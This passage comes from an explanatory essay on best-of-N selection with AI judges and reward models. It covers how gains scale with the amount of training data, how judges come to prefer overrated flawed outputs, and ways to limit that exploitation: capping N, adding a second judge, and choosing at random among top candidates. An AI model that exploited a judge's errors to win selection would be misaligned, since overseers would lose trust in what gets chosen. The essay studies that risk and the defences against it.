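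Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design to measure how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the judge. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then tried best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses on each of 128 new prompts. The greatest improvement over an unselected response grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

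Their theory explains why growth is so slow. A judge trained on M comparisons has been trained on at most 2M responses, and in their model it has no information about any others. Selecting with it can do no better than finding the best relevant response among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the measurements almost as well as its square root, so the exact formula is uncertain. But the improvement clearly didn't grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The pattern also persisted when random errors reversed a third of the training verdicts.

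More recent judges can still be useful with many more candidates than the eight drafts in the earlier examples. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two open models chose among answers to open-ended questions, and a larger model graded the choices. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. This is a 2.2-fold increase, close to the 2.1-fold increase that normally distributed errors would predict, so these results show no sign of harm from large errors. But one of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same family as the grader, and any mistakes they share would look like improvements.

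Other tests give more reason for concern. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had model judges choose among 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and ran every program to check whether it worked. In several model families, the judges' ratings differed from the programs' actual success, and whether the ratings were too high or too low depended on how strict the judge's instructions were. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of AI research agents were less accurate at finding the one sound piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one. Some of that drop is unavoidable. If a judge is right 90% of the time against each of five alternatives and its errors are independent, it picks the sound work only 59% of the time.

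The number of candidates, N, at which harm begins depends on the judge and the task. Khalaf and colleagues argue that true quality can change direction only once as N grows. If so, an overseer could try several values of N on prompts whose outputs she can check, and stop where quality peaks. But their theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose one draft in 100,000 is superb and the judge prefers it even to flukes, the poor drafts it overrates. Quality then rises with N, falls once flukes appear, and rises again when N reaches the hundreds of thousands. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the judge's rating rises, which is plausible for most practical values of N.

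### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is to limit N. In the fluke example, if a share q of drafts are flukes, the best number to draw is about √(2/q). That is 14 drafts when 1% are flukes and 45 when 0.1% are. A reviewer who pays for each draft will often stop sooner, as she did at nine, so the limit matters more to an organisation that can produce a thousand drafts for almost nothing. To estimate q, it should have people check past winners instead of random drafts, because selection concentrates the flukes. When 1% of all drafts are flukes and each prompt gets 14 drafts, 13% of the winners are flukes.

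A second judge can choose between the first judge's top two drafts. After a knockout among 16 drafts, the first judge's second choice must be one of the four that lost to the winner, so finding it takes three more comparisons. With the normal-error judge, adding a second judge that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors raises the expected quality of the final choice from 1.25 to about 1.35 standard deviations. The first judge alone would need about six more drafts to achieve the same improvement. The benefit is larger with flukes, where the expected quantile rises from 0.88 to 0.94 with 16 drafts and from 0.68 to 0.90 with 100.

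These gains depend on the second judge making different mistakes from the first, and the closest measurement suggests that model judges only partly do. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) tuned a procedure for generating research hypotheses to raise one judge's ratings, and a smaller share of the resulting hypotheses was true. A second judge rated them lower for quality but, like the first, higher for novelty, so its total rating still rose slightly (by 0 to 0.33 points). Using the second judge might therefore have removed much of the undeserved increase in rating without reversing the choice. The experiment covered only one procedure from one round of tuning, and it did not use the second judge to choose between finalists. Aouad and colleagues also cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that combining several reward models reduces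 such exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

The judge can also work out its own answer before looking at the candidates, if the task allows it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, this helped every Qwen3 judge that could solve the coding problems, but it made the smallest judge, which couldn't solve them, perform worse.

Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the top candidates. The overseer draws N candidates, keeps the 1/M that the judge ranks highest and picks one of these at random. M then determines how much she relies on the judge, and increasing N adds no risk. With a hundred drafts and a 1% fluke rate, a random choice from the top ten has an expected quantile of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for the judge's top choice. But with the normal-error judge, which makes no such errors, choosing at random lowers the expected quality from 1.77 to 1.22 standard deviations.

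An overseer who only compares drafts in pairs would have to do extra work to find the top ten of a hundred. She can get almost the same result with a reference draft that the judge prefers to nine in ten fresh drafts. The first draft to beat it is a random member of the judge's top tenth, which is what Sriraman and Block's method approximates. A moderate reference therefore limits selection pressure, which increases if almost nothing can beat the reference. If far fewer drafts beat the reference than she expected, she should suspect the next one that does and ask someone else to read it before she sends it.
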